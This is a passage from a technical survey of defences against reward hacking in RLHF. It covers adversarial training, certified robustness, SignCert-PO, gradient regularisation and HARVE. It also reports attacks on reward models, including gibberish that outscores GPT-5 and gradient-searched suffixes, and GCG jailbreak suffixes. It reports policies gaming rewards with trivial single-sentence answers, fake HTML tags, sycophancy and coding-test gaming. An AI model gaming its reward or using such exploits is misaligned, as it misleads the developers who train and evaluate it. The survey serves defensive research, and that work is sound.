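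More frequent updates are not clearly better either. When Beigi and colleagues updated the Auditor once for every three Hacker updates, sycophancy was 40.6%, compared with 36.4% at one for every five, 36.1% at one for every seven and 38.2% at one for every ten. Separate rounds worked well for Kirchner and colleagues, whose larger verifiers resisted all three attackers after one round of retraining. All three groups also kept old attacks in the training data, which may matter more than having both sides learn at once. A developer who hardens a reward model in rounds can also keep old attacks.

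### Attackers from outside the game

Kirchner and colleagues ran the clearest test against attackers that had not taken part in training, but these attackers belonged to the same model family and worked on the same kind of problem. The researchers note that a fuller test would include gradient-guided searches for adversarial text.

Juneja and colleagues did not attack their finished process reward model. The Gemma policy trained against it is a partial substitute for an attack, because it came from a different model family and was maximising the reward. The other solvers made only ordinary mistakes for the reward model to catch.

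Beigi and colleagues tested their defence on kinds of exploit it had not been trained to detect. An Auditor trained only on sycophancy reduced average response length from 347 tokens to 178, close to the 162 achieved by an Auditor trained on length itself. The same Auditor cut gaming of coding tasks only from 61.3% to 48.2%, while one trained on coding cut it to 19.6%. Flattery and excessive length seem to leave similar traces in the reward model, and tampering with tests different ones. A developer would therefore need to know roughly which kinds of exploit to expect, or train on a wide enough range to cover them.

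## Certified defences: from word-edit guarantees to a certificate on the policy update

Adversarial training can only teach a reward model about failures that an attacker has already found. A certificate would cover every change within a stated limit, including untried ones. Randomized smoothing gives such certificates for images by adding Gaussian noise to pixel values. Words are discrete, so certificates for text rely on swapping, hiding or deleting them instead. Nobody seems to have published such a certificate for a reward model. The closest method in RLHF is SignCert-PO (2026), whose certificate covers changes to the reward model's weights rather than to the text.

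### Hiding most of the words

SAFER (Ye, Gong and Liu, 2020) certifies a text classifier against attacks that swap words for synonyms from a fixed list. These swaps rarely change the correct label, just as tiny changes to an image rarely do. But considering only synonym swaps excludes many real attacks. In *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting*, Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023) point out that someone trying to get past a chatbot's safeguards can add a gibberish string longer than the request itself, which synonym certificates don't cover.

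RanMASK, a 2021 method by Zeng and colleagues, allows any replacement words and limits only how many words the attacker may change. It makes many copies of the text, hides random words in each, and takes the classifier's majority answer. An attacker who changes a few words can affect only the copies that show at least one of those words.

Suppose a judge has to decide whether a 200-word response is acceptable, and for each vote it sees a new random selection of 20 words. If an attacker changes r words, the probability that a vote sees none of them is

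C(200 − r, 20) / C(200, 20)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k words from n. One changed word stays hidden with probability 180/200. If it does, a second stays hidden with probability 179/199, and so on.

| Changed words | Probability that a vote sees none of them |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 |
| 3 | 0.73 |
| 5 | 0.59 |
| 6 | 0.53 |
| 7 | 0.47 |

A vote stays the same if its input contains none of the changed words. In the worst case, every other vote flips. If the votes on the original response were unanimous, the verdict is safe as long as the probability that a vote's input contains no changed word stays above one half, so the certificate covers at most six changed words. If only 90% of the votes agreed, it covers at most four.

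The guarantee covers more word changes when the judge sees fewer words. For a 200-word argument, a unanimous verdict is safe against 13 changes if 10 words are visible in each vote. With 100 visible, it isn't safe against even one, because the changed word is visible in half the votes. But few judges could assess the argument from 10 scattered words.

### Radii reported in 2026

*CluCERT* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) applied this kind of counting to ChatGPT-3.5. A language model first shortens the text to its most informative words. The method then makes 1,000 copies, replaces random words in each with synonyms, groups the copies by meaning, and counts votes only from the largest group. The table shows the average number of changed words that the certificate covers, for CluCERT and for RanMASK with the same shortening step.

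| Task | RanMASK | CluCERT |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment (SST-2) | 1.24 | 1.58 |
| News topics (AG News) | 2.78 | 3.51 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 0.80 | 1.16 |

Even these small numbers may be too high. The proof assumes that a copy no longer depends on the words the method replaced. But the replacements are synonyms of those words, so an attacker who changes a word can also change what replaces it. The certificate also counts changes only in the shortened version of the text, and the shortening step itself depends on the attacker's text.

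The mathematics result also shows why stability isn't always desirable. Changing one number in a word problem usually changes the correct answer, so a certificate that guarantees the same answer after any one-word change guarantees a wrong answer to many of the altered problems.

Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment*, claim much larger radii for a safety classifier built on Llama-3-8B. They hide a random selection of the user's tokens from the model's attention but keep the system's instructions visible. They also fine-tune the model on partly hidden prompts, because ordinary language models perform poorly on text with gaps. They report average radii of 14 to 15 tokens with 70% of the tokens visible, and a median of 28 with 10% visible.

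Their proof doesn't support these figures. If s is the probability that a vote includes no changed token, the proof requires the winning answer's lead to exceed 2 − 2s, while the theorem as stated requires only 1 − 2s. With 70% of the tokens visible, a single changed token appears in 70% of the votes, which is enough to overturn a unanimous verdict. The proof therefore certifies no changes at that setting, and about six when 10% of the tokens are visible. Even the theorem's weaker condition allows at most seven changes at 70%, given the 100,000 samples that Cheng and colleagues used.

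Their measurements under attack don't depend on the theorem. With 70% of the tokens visible, the success rate of GCG, the gradient-guided suffix attack, fell from 84.2% to 1.2%. They also tested how hiding tokens affects reasoning on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects. Accuracy was 68.3% with 90% of the tokens visible and 34.2% with 10% visible, while guessing would get about 25%. A reward model judging responses from a tenth of their tokens would probably lose much of its accuracy too.

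### Erasing what the attacker added

Erase-and-check, the method that Kumar and colleagues introduced, gives a guarantee without any voting. It protects a filter that detects harmful prompts. If the attacker can only add tokens to the end, it works as follows:

1. Run the filter on the whole prompt.
2. Delete the last token and run the filter again, then delete another, up to a maximum of d deletions.
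3. Label the prompt harmful if the filter objects to any version.

If the attacker added at most d tokens, one of the shortened versions is the original harmful prompt, so the method catches the attack whenever the filter would have caught the original. Kumar and colleagues could therefore measure certified accuracy just by testing the filter on ordinary harmful prompts. Certified accuracy was 92% with Llama 2 as the filter and 100% with DistilBERT, a small classifier they trained for the task. With d = 20, the method passed 97% and 98% of safe prompts respectively.

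This takes 21 runs of the filter per prompt. If the attacker can insert tokens anywhere, the method has to try deleting every possible combination, which takes about 79 million runs for a 100-token prompt with up to five added tokens.

The guarantee doesn't cover attacks that make a safe prompt look harmful, but Kumar and colleagues see little reason for anyone to attempt them. Reward hacking is similarly one-sided, since a policy gains only from raising its scores. A developer could therefore score a response and every version of it with up to 20 final tokens removed, then use the lowest score. Adding up to 20 tokens to the end of a poor response could then never raise its reward above the score for the response without them.

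That would be a certificate for a reward model, but probably not a useful one. Removing the last 20 tokens of a good solution may remove its final answer, so the lowest score would often penalise good responses. Text that exploits the reward model also doesn't have to come at the end.

### Why a text certificate would cover so little

The finding that no one has published a certificate for reward models is tentative, because a relevant result may exist in a neighbouring field, most likely certified ranking. A search engine's ranking model also compares scores, so a guarantee that changing a few words can't lift a poor passage above a good one would apply to a pair of responses with little alteration. The basic mathematics is not an obstacle, because, as Ono and colleagues note, deciding which of two responses scores higher is a two-class problem, which randomized smoothing can certify.

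The larger obstacle is that an RLHF policy writes the whole response. It may change all 200 words, and then every vote depends on changed words, so the certificate guarantees nothing.

Changing six words or fewer can change the correct verdict. For example, changing one number in a medical answer can turn a safe dose into a fatal one, but the certificate would guarantee the same verdict on both answers.

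RLHF also trains on scores, which are harder to hold steady than verdicts. Suppose a developer limits scores to between 0 and 1 and averages them over random selections of 20 words. Changing one word could still move the average by up to 0.1. If the policy's responses to a prompt are about equally good, that shift could turn an above-average score into a below-average one.

### How far the reward model can change before an update reverses

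Ono and colleagues argue that the most important property of a response's advantage is its sign. Their method, SignCert-PO, measures how much the reward model would have to change to flip that sign.

Most reward models first turn the prompt and response into a long list of numbers, called features. A final layer, the linear head, multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results:

r = w · h + b

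Here h is the list of features, w the head's weights and b a constant. The advantage is the score minus the group's average, so the constant cancels out, which leaves

A = w · (h − h̄)

where h̄ is the group's average feature list. If the head's weights change by δ, the advantage changes by δ · (h − h̄). By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, that change can't be larger than the length of δ times the length of h − h̄. The sign is therefore safe against any change to the head shorter than

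radius = |A| / ‖h − h̄‖

The radius is small when a response scores close to the group's average, or when its features are unusual for the group. The formula is exact for changes to the head and needs no sampling. Randomized smoothing gives the same radius when it adds Gaussian noise to the head's weights and uses the share of noisy heads that keep the sign in its formula.

Ono and colleagues then imagine an adversary that can change the head by up to ε and picks the worst change for each response. They train the policy on the advantage that remains:

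worst-case advantage = (1 − ε / radius) · A

If a response's features are a distance of 2 from the group's average and ε = 0.1, the method subtracts 0.2 (ε times the distance) from a positive advantage and adds 0.2 to a negative one. For an advantage of 0.6, the radius is 0.3 and the weight in brackets is 0.67, so the worst-case advantage is 0.4. For an advantage of 0.1, the radius is 0.05 and the weight is −1, so the worst-case advantage is −0.1.

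This design needs a separate adversary for each response. The advantages in a group sum to zero whichever head is used, so the worst case for their sum is also zero and provides no training signal. Ono and colleagues also analysed a single adversary that lowers the policy's average reward, but it adds the same correction for the whole group and can't distinguish reliable scores from unreliable ones. With separate adversaries, each response is scored by a different wrong head, so the method is more pessimistic than any single error in the head would justify.

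### Updates that go the other way

The negative weights make a response that scores slightly above average less likely and one that scores slightly below average more likely. Ono and colleagues reset ε for every batch so that a chosen share of the responses has a radius below it. In their best runs with the 1-billion-parameter Pythia model, that share was 40%, so training reversed two in every five updates, though most of the reversed updates were small.

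The certificate alone doesn't justify these reversals. A small radius means that some nearby head would give the opposite sign, but it doesn't make that sign more likely to be right. Ono and colleagues also consider a probabilistic version with a bell-shaped distribution of possible heads around the trained one. The average advantage over that distribution equals the original advantage, so its sign stays the same.

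Setting negative weights to zero would be less drastic, since training would ignore doubtful responses instead of reversing their updates. The published ablations don't include this version, so we don't know how much the reversals contribute.

### Results with a gold reward model

Ono and colleagues tested the method on TL;DR, a task of summarising Reddit posts, and on AlpacaFarm, a set of general instructions. They used a gold reward model to label the preference data and later to compare the policy's responses with reference responses. The gold model was an 8-billion-parameter Skywork model for smaller policies and GPT-4.1 Nano for larger ones. The policy and its reward model were the same size except in one later test.

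They compared SignCert-PO with ordinary reinforcement learning, an ensemble of three smaller reward models, BSPO and AdvPO. BSPO keeps the policy to responses that the policy behind the training data would plausibly write. AdvPO estimates a single reward model's uncertainty from its last-layer features and trains the policy on a pessimistic reward. AdvPO needs the reward model's training data for this, while SignCert-PO needs only the reward model. The table shows the percentage of comparisons each policy won.

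| Task and policy | Before RL | Ordinary RL | Ensemble | BSPO | AdvPO | SignCert-PO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TL;DR, Pythia 1B | 15.7 | 21.0 | 6.1 | 40.4 | 47.0 | 60.0 |
| TL;DR, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 27.3 | 66.9 | 59.6 | 78.3 | 58.1 | 66.0 |
| TL;DR, Pythia 2.8B | 25.2 | 63.6 | 38.1 | 50.0 | 69.1 | 72.0 |
| TL;DR, Qwen2.5 3B | 35.6 | 89.9 | 81.8 | 63.1 | 90.0 | 91.2 |
| AlpacaFarm, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 37.8 | 26.9 | 38.3 | 31.3 | 36.0 | 48.6 |
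| AlpacaFarm, Qwen2.5 3B | 47.9 | 42.3 | 46.9 | 43.8 | 48.6 | 50.8 |

SignCert-PO won clearly in two of the six settings, the smallest Pythia model on TL;DR and the smaller Qwen model on AlpacaFarm. In three others, it led the next-best method by one to three points, though this could be noise because several of the competing figures come from a single run. On TL;DR with the smaller Qwen model, BSPO won by 12 points and SignCert-PO did no better than ordinary training. Ono and colleagues found no public code for BSPO or AdvPO and wrote their own versions, so the original methods might score higher than the versions in the table.

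Much of SignCert-PO's largest gain came from avoiding a late decline. The ordinary Pythia 1B policy's win rate peaked at 55.8% during training and later fell to 21.0%, while SignCert-PO's peaked at 62.1% and ended at 60.0%. Stopping the ordinary run exactly at its peak would therefore have reduced SignCert-PO's final lead from 39 points to about four.

SignCert-PO doesn't replace the KL penalty. On the same task, the gold score collapsed with both SignCert-PO and ordinary training when the penalty was only 0.001. At 0.005 and 0.01, SignCert-PO did better than ordinary training.

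SignCert-PO helped only slightly in the one test with a larger policy, which was a single run. A Pythia policy with 6.9 billion parameters won 89.0% of comparisons after training with SignCert-PO and 87.3% after ordinary training, both using a 1-billion-parameter reward model. Ordinary training had raised the win rate from 46.4% without any obvious reward hacking in the final result, so there was little for a defence to prevent.

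SignCert-PO took about as long per training step as ordinary training (7.47 and 7.54 seconds for Pythia 1B), because the reward model computes the features anyway. It also kept its lead when Gemma-3-27B, a model unrelated to the others in the experiment, judged the Pythia 1B summaries. SignCert-PO's summaries won 43.7% of comparisons with the references, compared with 25.1% for AdvPO and 13.3% for ordinary training. No people judged the responses.

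### Small advantages and confident mistakes

Ono and colleagues illustrate the method with a small simulation in which two bad responses have the highest scores in the group but very unusual features. These responses have small radii, so SignCert-PO gives them little weight, and the policy doesn't learn to produce them.

In the real training runs, unusual features mattered much less. Across responses sorted by weight, the size of the advantage varied strongly, while feature distance stayed almost flat. A simpler version that used only the size of the advantage reached 54.3% on Pythia 1B, achieving about 85% of SignCert-PO's gain over ordinary training. Most of the benefit therefore came from giving less weight to responses with scores close to the average, rather than from detecting exploits.

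The invented example from the start of the report shows the difference. Its four responses deserved scores of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.0, but the reward model gave the last one 2.0, so the advantages were −0.6, −0.4, −0.2 and +1.2. Suppose all four have a feature distance of 2 and ε is 0.15. The method moves each advantage by 0.3, giving −0.3, −0.1, +0.1 and +0.9. The best response's advantage now has the right sign, but the worst response still gets by far the largest upward push. Its feature distance would have to exceed 8 to reverse that push.

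Ono and colleagues acknowledge that the method targets only errors of sign, although errors of size can matter too.

Their results with more preference data also raise doubts about how much correct signs help. The main Pythia 1B experiment used 116,000 preference pairs. With about ten times as many pairs, the best SignCert-PO setting won 77.9% of comparisons, while ordinary training won 55.3%. With 20 times as many, ordinary training won 64.1%, while all six SignCert-PO settings won between 43.0% and 56.1%.

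In that last experiment, the reward model stayed most accurate in the setting with the lowest win rate. During training, it ranked pairs of the policy's responses in the same order as the gold model 69.2% of the time, compared with 59.8% under ordinary training. Each figure comes from one run, and Ono and colleagues report that the reward model overfitted when they used more than a million pairs. Still, a policy can evidently keep producing responses that its reward model ranks fairly accurately and yet learn less from it.

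### What the certificate guarantees

The guarantee covers the sign of one response's advantage, for one group of responses, under small changes to the linear head. It doesn't establish that the sign is correct. If a reward model confidently overrates a response with ordinary features, the radius is large and the response keeps most of its weight. The guarantee also doesn't cover changes to the text, since altering a single word can change every feature.

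The radius also doesn't cover changes to the reward model outside its head. Ono and colleagues would have preferred a radius for changes to all the weights, but computing one requires a separate gradient for every response, and they ran out of memory even with fairly small reward models. They prove that, to a first approximation, the radius for the head is never smaller than the one for the whole model. The head's radius can therefore overstate how much the whole model could change before the sign flipped.

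The radius works better as a rough ranking of responses. When Ono and colleagues added random noise to all of the reward model's weights, signs with a larger radius stayed the same more often, with a rank correlation of 0.72. The correlation was 0.67 when noise was added to the input embeddings. Signs with a larger radius also agreed more often with the gold model. These correlations are useful, but they were measured on particular models and are not part of the proof.

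The choice of ε further weakens the link to certification. An image certificate uses a fixed distance, and a better classifier can certify more pictures at that distance. SignCert-PO instead treats a fixed share of every batch as unreliable, however good the reward model is. Ono and colleagues chose that share by the gold model's win rate on the evaluation prompts. On Pythia 1B, a share of 10% gave no improvement over ordinary training, while 40% gave the full gain. A developer without a gold model would find the share hard to tune.

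### Smoothness without a certificate

A related method doesn't assess individual responses at all. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, argue that reward hacking often means climbing a sharp peak in the reward, where small changes to the policy would lower the score a lot. Three members of the team also worked on SignCert-PO. Their method steers training towards flatter regions by maximising

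average reward − γ · ‖gradient‖²

The gradient measures how the average reward changes with the policy's weights, and γ sets the strength of the penalty. Applying the penalty involves computing the gradient, moving the weights a small step along it, and computing it again. The difference between the two gradients shows how to change the weights to make the gradient smaller. In one mathematics experiment, this increased the time for a policy update from 60 to 150 milliseconds, a small addition to the 7.4 seconds spent generating the responses.

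The theoretical argument is that the penalty favours flat maxima, around which similar responses rarely get very different scores. If true quality changes gradually from one response to the next, then whenever two similar responses get very different scores, at least one of the scores must be wrong. Having fewer such pairs therefore reduces this kind of error. The proof does not bound errors of other kinds. It also assumes that responses are points in a continuous space and that the policy is Gaussian, and neither assumption holds for text.

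The table compares the method against no regularisation and against a KL penalty. In the AlpacaFarm rows, GPT-4.1 Nano compared the responses with reference responses. In the GSM8K rows, a 1.5-billion-parameter language model graded the mathematics during training, and the figures show true accuracy after training.

| Task and policy size | No regularisation | KL penalty | Gradient regularisation |
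|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaFarm, 0.5 billion | 12.8% | 16.9% | 18.5% |
| AlpacaFarm, 1.5 billion | 21.7% | 27.6% | 29.2% |
| AlpacaFarm, 3 billion | 44.2% | 52.8% | 59.2% |
| GSM8K, 0.5 billion | 20.7% | 24.2% | 41.0% |
| GSM8K, 1.5 billion | 1.9% | 55.5% | 67.8% |

The gains were largest where the reward was easiest to exploit. Without regularisation, the 0.5-billion-parameter policy learned to exploit the judge with extra brackets and invented HTML tags, even though the judge was given the correct answer. The gradient grew at about the time this began, so a developer might be able to use that growth as a warning sign.

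Ackermann and colleagues also trained Pythia 1B on TL;DR, with the same Skywork gold model as in the SignCert-PO experiments. Their ordinary reinforcement learning run with a tuned KL penalty won 62.2% of comparisons, compared with 21.0% in Ono and colleagues' main experiment. The reward models may have learned from different amounts of data, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but SignCert-PO's 60.0% looks less impressive beside the 62.2%. Ackermann and colleagues raised their figure to 78.1% by regularly resetting the KL penalty's reference model to the current policy and training long enough after each reset for the gradient to shrink.

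They warn that the method could favour regions that are flat but wrong, although they did not see this happen. A reward model's preference for longer summaries might be one example. If each extra sentence raises the score slightly, there is no sharp peak to penalise.

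## How leading reward models fare under strong attack in 2026

Researchers mostly tested these defences on reward models they had trained themselves. In 2026, three other groups tested reward models that anyone can download. One of these models, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, ranked first among the more than 100 evaluated in *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), with an average score of 84.1 out of 100 across six domains. Most of the domains test how often a reward model picks the one good response out of four.

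### Gibberish that outscores GPT-5

In *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, Zhang, Huo and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a language model to attack this reward model and a Qwen-based one from the same series. The attacker learned only from the reward model's scores. A fixed step scrambled the attacker's fluent text before scoring, so it searched outside natural language.

After training on 10,000 real user prompts, the attacker wrote eight responses to each of 100 new ones. An attack succeeded if its response scored higher than GPT-5's answer to the same prompt. Nobody had to judge the responses, because gibberish is plainly worse than a coherent answer. The table shows average scores, with success rates in brackets. The two reward models use different scales.

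| Text scored | Llama-based reward model | Qwen-based reward model |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 answers | +17.48 | +8.12 |
| Random tokens | −3.42 (0%) | −7.94 (1.0%) |
| Attack with one scrambling | +33.64 (97.6%) | +16.86 (97.9%) |
| Attack with another scrambling | +43.78 (100%) | +14.81 (92.9%) |

Random tokens scored badly, so unfamiliar text alone is not enough to fool these models. Scrambling alone wasn't enough either. Before training, the attack averaged −18.15 and succeeded about 1% of the time; it later reached +43.78. In one example, the prompt asked for a five-sentence story about a girl and her dog. The attacker's response repeated programming terms among scraps of several languages and scored 43.75, while GPT-5's story scored 30.63.

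Response length affected the score in the one attack where Zhang and colleagues tested it. When they cut the responses to 1,792 tokens or fewer, the average score stayed below GPT-5's. At the full 2,048 tokens, it jumped from about +7 to above +30. A shorter length limit would have stopped that attacker, but probably not one trained under that limit, because training rewarded only the complete response.

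### What the KL penalty would change

Ordinary RLHF would probably not produce such text. Zhang and colleagues switched off the KL penalty, which would normally be very large for gibberish. Suppose the starting model gives each of 2,048 gibberish tokens a probability of 1 in 50,000. A policy that always wrote them would diverge from the starting model by about 22,000 nats and score about 26 points above GPT-5's average. The penalty would outweigh that gain at any penalty weight β above about 0.0012, and Tamber and colleagues used 0.01 and 0.02. In practice the penalty would be smaller, because the attacks repeat themselves and language models give repeated text a high probability.

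A policy would also have to produce the gibberish before training could reinforce it, and a chatbot almost never writes 2,000 tokens of nonsense. The scrambling step removes this obstacle by turning everything the attacker writes into nonsense before it reaches the reward model.

The attack is a more direct threat when the text doesn't come from a policy under a KL penalty. Developers also use reward models to filter data, as Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) point out in *One Bias After Another*. Someone could plant high-scoring junk in text that a developer collects, though a simple check for readable language should catch this kind of junk.

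### Process reward models under three kinds of pressure

Tiwari and colleagues tested three process reward models for mathematics: two Skywork models, with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, and a Qwen model with 7 billion. All three give scores between 0 and 1.

They first edited existing solutions and recorded how the scores from the two 7-billion-parameter models changed. Harmless edits, such as rephrasing a step or making it longer, lowered the average score by no more than 0.04. The table shows the average change after edits that should have lowered the score.

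| Edit | Qwen 7B | Skywork 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Change the numbers in the question | −0.85 | −0.45 |
| Add an unfounded assumption to the solution | −0.78 | −0.15 |
| Swap in an unrelated question | −0.32 | −0.20 |
| Remove the question | −0.07 | −0.20 |

Swapping in an unrelated question should make almost any solution worthless, yet neither model's average score fell by more than a third of the scale. Tiwari and colleagues write that Skywork reliably catches swapped questions and Qwen mostly misses them, but in their own averages Qwen's score fell slightly more. Some of the smaller drops may be reasonable. In their example of an unfounded assumption, the added sentence says that two numbers are greater than 20, and the rest of the calculation does not change.

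Next, they used gradients to search for a short string that would raise the scores of eight flawed solutions to problems from AIME 2024, a difficult mathematics competition. They then added the same string to eight flawed solutions to problems from the 2025 competition. The table shows average scores before and after adding 100 tokens.

| Process reward model | 2024 solutions | 2025 solutions |
|---|---|---|
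| Skywork 1.5B | 0.24 → 0.95 | 0.31 → 0.92 |
| Skywork 7B | 0.29 → 0.35 | 0.32 → 0.38 |
| Qwen 7B | 0.66 → 0.44 | 0.29 → 0.25 |

The attack worked well only on the smallest model. Tiwari and colleagues conclude that size gives some protection and that Qwen resists the attack entirely, perhaps because it scores a solution by its worst step. But an attack that ends with a lower score than it started with has failed to find what it was searching for. Image researchers learned to distrust such failures as evidence of robustness, because the gradients guiding the search may have been useless.

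The third test supports that suspicion. Tiwari and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter policy on the 2024 problems, using only a process reward model's score as the reward. Against the Qwen model, which had seemed robust, the policy reached a perfect score of 1.0 within 100 training steps, while its accuracy fell to zero. It had learned to write a single sentence saying it would solve the problem step by step. The reward model was trained to find the first wrong step, and that sentence contains no mistake to penalise.

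Training against the smaller Skywork model raised the policy's reward from about 0.1 to above 0.8, but the policy wrote elaborate, flawed solutions and its accuracy never exceeded 3–4%. To see what had raised the reward, Tiwari and colleagues had its solutions to the 2025 problems reworded without changing the mathematics. The average score fell from 0.64 to 0.47. The original policy had scored 0.25, so about 43% of the gain depended on style. The rest of the gain remained after rewording, but the low accuracy during training gives little reason to attribute it to better reasoning.

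Accuracy did not rise with the reward in either run. But the policy was very small for such hard problems and produced almost no correct solutions for training to reinforce. A stronger policy could gain reward by solving more problems, as the 12-billion-parameter Gemma policy did when Juneja and colleagues trained it against process reward models. The two runs therefore show that a policy can raise these rewards without learning any mathematics, but they do not show how often a capable policy would do so.

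### Matched pairs from law and everyday questions

*HARVE* (Liu, Bo and colleagues, 2026) introduces RewardHackBench, a set of 1,203 response pairs covering 13 patterns of error. Of these, 784 concern law, policy or compliance, and the other 419 come from the original RewardBench. For the legal pairs, two New York attorneys wrote or revised the questions and correct answers, and GPT-5-mini rewrote each answer to add one flaw, such as an invented court case or a missing part of a legal test. Law students then reviewed the pairs. The flawed legal answers are on average only 1% longer than the correct ones, so a reward model can't do well just by preferring shorter answers.

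Eight downloadable reward models, with 0.6 to 20 billion parameters, scored the correct answer above the flawed one in 67.5% to 84.1% of test pairs overall, where guessing would get 50%. Accuracy varied widely by type of flaw. When the flawed answer left out appropriate caveats such as "likely" or "generally", one 3-billion-parameter model preferred the correct answer only 21% of the time. When the flawed answer reversed the burden of proof, six of the eight models got every pair right.

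RewardHackBench uses fixed examples and does not search for the responses that would most fool a given model. It is therefore a much milder test than the gibberish attack, though its errors are closer to what a policy might learn to write.

### Removing a subspace from the reward head

HARVE, the repair that Liu and colleagues propose, changes only the weights w of the linear head, the final layer that SignCert-PO's certificate covers. The edit has four steps:

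1. Choose the three or four legal patterns on which the reward model does worst in the training pairs.
2. For each pattern, take the pairs in which the flawed answer outscores the correct one, and average the difference between their features. This gives one direction per pattern.
3. Find the subspace that these directions span, meaning every combination of them.
4. Subtract the part of w that lies in that subspace:

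w_new = w − α · P · w

Here P projects w onto the subspace, and α sets the strength of the edit. The directions usually overlap, so subtracting them one at a time could remove the shared part twice, which the projection avoids. If w is (3, 4) and the only direction lies along the first feature, setting α = 1 changes w to (0, 4), and the score no longer depends on that feature.

Suppose the flawed answers used in step 2 outscored the correct ones by 2.0 on average before the edit. Setting α = 1 reduces that average gap to zero, and setting α = 1.25 makes the flawed answers score 0.5 lower than the correct ones. Liu and colleagues chose values from 1.1 to 2.5 for the eight models, so every edit reversed the average preference for flawed answers.

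They compared HARVE with fine-tuning on the 157 training pairs mixed with three or five times as many ordinary preference pairs. The table shows their published results averaged over the eight models, with only the stronger of the two mixtures included for fine-tuning. RM-Bench tests whether a reward model prefers a correct response when style favours a wrong one.

| Share of pairs ranked correctly | Original | Fine-tuned | HARVE |
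|---|---|---|---|
| Patterns chosen for repair | 62.3% | 69.6% | 86.2% |
| Other patterns | 79.9% | 82.1% | 80.9% |
| RM-Bench, hard version | 56.4% | 57.0% | 61.7% |

On the chosen patterns, HARVE scored 24.0 points higher than the original models and 16.6 higher than fine-tuning, though the paper's text gives smaller gains of 21.1 and 13.7 points. Fine-tuning did better on the other patterns, where HARVE's edit slightly lowered three models' scores. About half of the RM-Bench gain came from one model. RM-Bench also isn't an independent test, because Liu and colleagues used it to help choose α.

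The fine-tuning was also very light. It trained small add-ons for three passes over at most 942 pairs and froze the head, the only part HARVE changes. Adv-RM retrains the whole reward model with about 1,000 attacks, and Liu and colleagues did not compare HARVE with anything on that scale. Still, HARVE needs no training and as few as three pairs for a direction, so it is easy enough to repeat whenever a developer finds a new pattern.

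Fein and colleagues used nearly the same repair, but removed a direction from the features instead of the head. For a linear head, this gives the same score as HARVE with α = 1. The repair reduced biases about length, expressions of uncertainty and the order of answers, but did little to reduce sycophancy or a preference for particular language models' writing styles. HARVE improved scores in a category called "sycophantic", but that category includes missing caveats, which are closer to the uncertainty bias.

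Fein and colleagues also found that several newer reward models, trained on data chosen to remove the preference for long answers, now penalised length and sometimes ranked a short wrong solution above a long correct one. A policy trained against a model that HARVE had over-corrected might similarly learn to add needless caveats. This is untested, because Liu and colleagues did not train a policy against any of the edited models.

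### Benchmark rank and robustness

A high rank on RewardBench 2 shows that a reward model is good at judging ordinary responses. The benchmark's responses come from people and from 20 language models, none trained to exploit the reward model under test. Malik and colleagues found that its scores predicted best-of-n sampling results well and were a helpful guide for RLHF. But they warn against simply choosing the top scorer, because results can get much worse when the policy and the reward model come from different model families. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that among top models on the original RewardBench, higher scores correlated with worse results after RLHF.

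A reward model can also do well on tests that target style and still fail under attack. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) reproduces results in which Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B scored 86.5% on the hard version of RM-Bench, while a 340-billion-parameter Nemotron reward model scored 56.1%. The Skywork model is therefore unusually resistant to attractive style, yet it gave gibberish higher scores than GPT-5's answers. Fein and colleagues also found biases in it and four other models, including a preference for confident wrong answers over hedged wrong ones.

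Different tests can also rank the same models differently. The table shows the four models that appear in both the RM-Bench results and RewardHackBench.

| Reward model | RM-Bench, all levels | RewardHackBench |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork V2, 3 billion (Llama) | 81.1% | 82.8% |
| Skywork V2, 0.6 billion (Qwen) | 74.4% | 67.5% |
| InternLM2, 20 billion | 72.1% | 79.9% |
| Skywork v0.2, 8 billion (Llama) | 64.7% | 84.1% |

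Of the four models, the one with the lowest RM-Bench score did best on RewardHackBench. It is also the most-downloaded dedicated reward model among those examined in *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026). Four models are too few to measure a correlation, but these results show how much a claim of robustness depends on the test.

Some researchers still treat benchmark accuracy as evidence against reward hacking. *ARES* (2026), which describes a method for repairing a reward model and its policy together, evaluates the repaired reward model on RewardBench partly to "rule out the possibility of reward hacking". The model's safety score of 97.6% shows that it ranks the benchmark's safety pairs well, but the score can't rule out reward hacking because the benchmark contains no responses from a policy trained against the repaired model. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026)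 tested the link more directly by training policies against 13 reward models. Accuracy predicted the results better when it accounted for how harmful each error would be, but the paper concludes that a robust evaluation may have to look beyond ranking accuracy.

### Hardened models have not faced these attacks

None of the three groups tested a reward model hardened by adversarial training. Zhang and colleagues attacked two standard Skywork models and left adversarial training on their gibberish to future work. Tiwari and colleagues recommend adversarial training but did not try it. Liu and colleagues edited models with HARVE, which hardens them in a looser sense, but tested them only on fixed pairs.

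The nearest evidence comes from a different kind of test. *Alignment Tampering* (2026) found that three reward models built for robustness, including one trained with RRM, all favoured responses containing the word "AI". Beigi and colleagues had also found that Adv-RM left much of the sycophancy and gaming in place.

Hardening reward models against gibberish might be fairly easy, since every example can be labelled bad with certainty and a model loses nothing useful by scoring nonsense low. The Waterloo models had already learned not to score a response higher when part of it is scrambled. But their training made only one small change at a time to real text, so it never covered the kind of text an attacker searches when starting from pure nonsense. Running the gibberish attack on the Waterloo models, or on an 8-billion-parameter Adv-RM model, would require only the model's scores and one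 reinforcement-learning run.

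## Why the methods have not been adopted at scale

NVIDIA's researchers attacked a 340-billion-parameter reward model but retrained only 8-billion-parameter models. The table compares the main attempts to harden a reward model. "Largest attacked" includes both tests on fixed examples and searches for new ones.

| Work | Largest attacked | Largest hardened | Why the bad response counts as bad | What the attacker may change | Policy trained with RL? | Added cost |
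|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bukharin and colleagues, Adv-RM | 340 billion | 8 billion | A second reward model scores it very low | The whole response | Yes | 448 GPU-hours on top of 224 |
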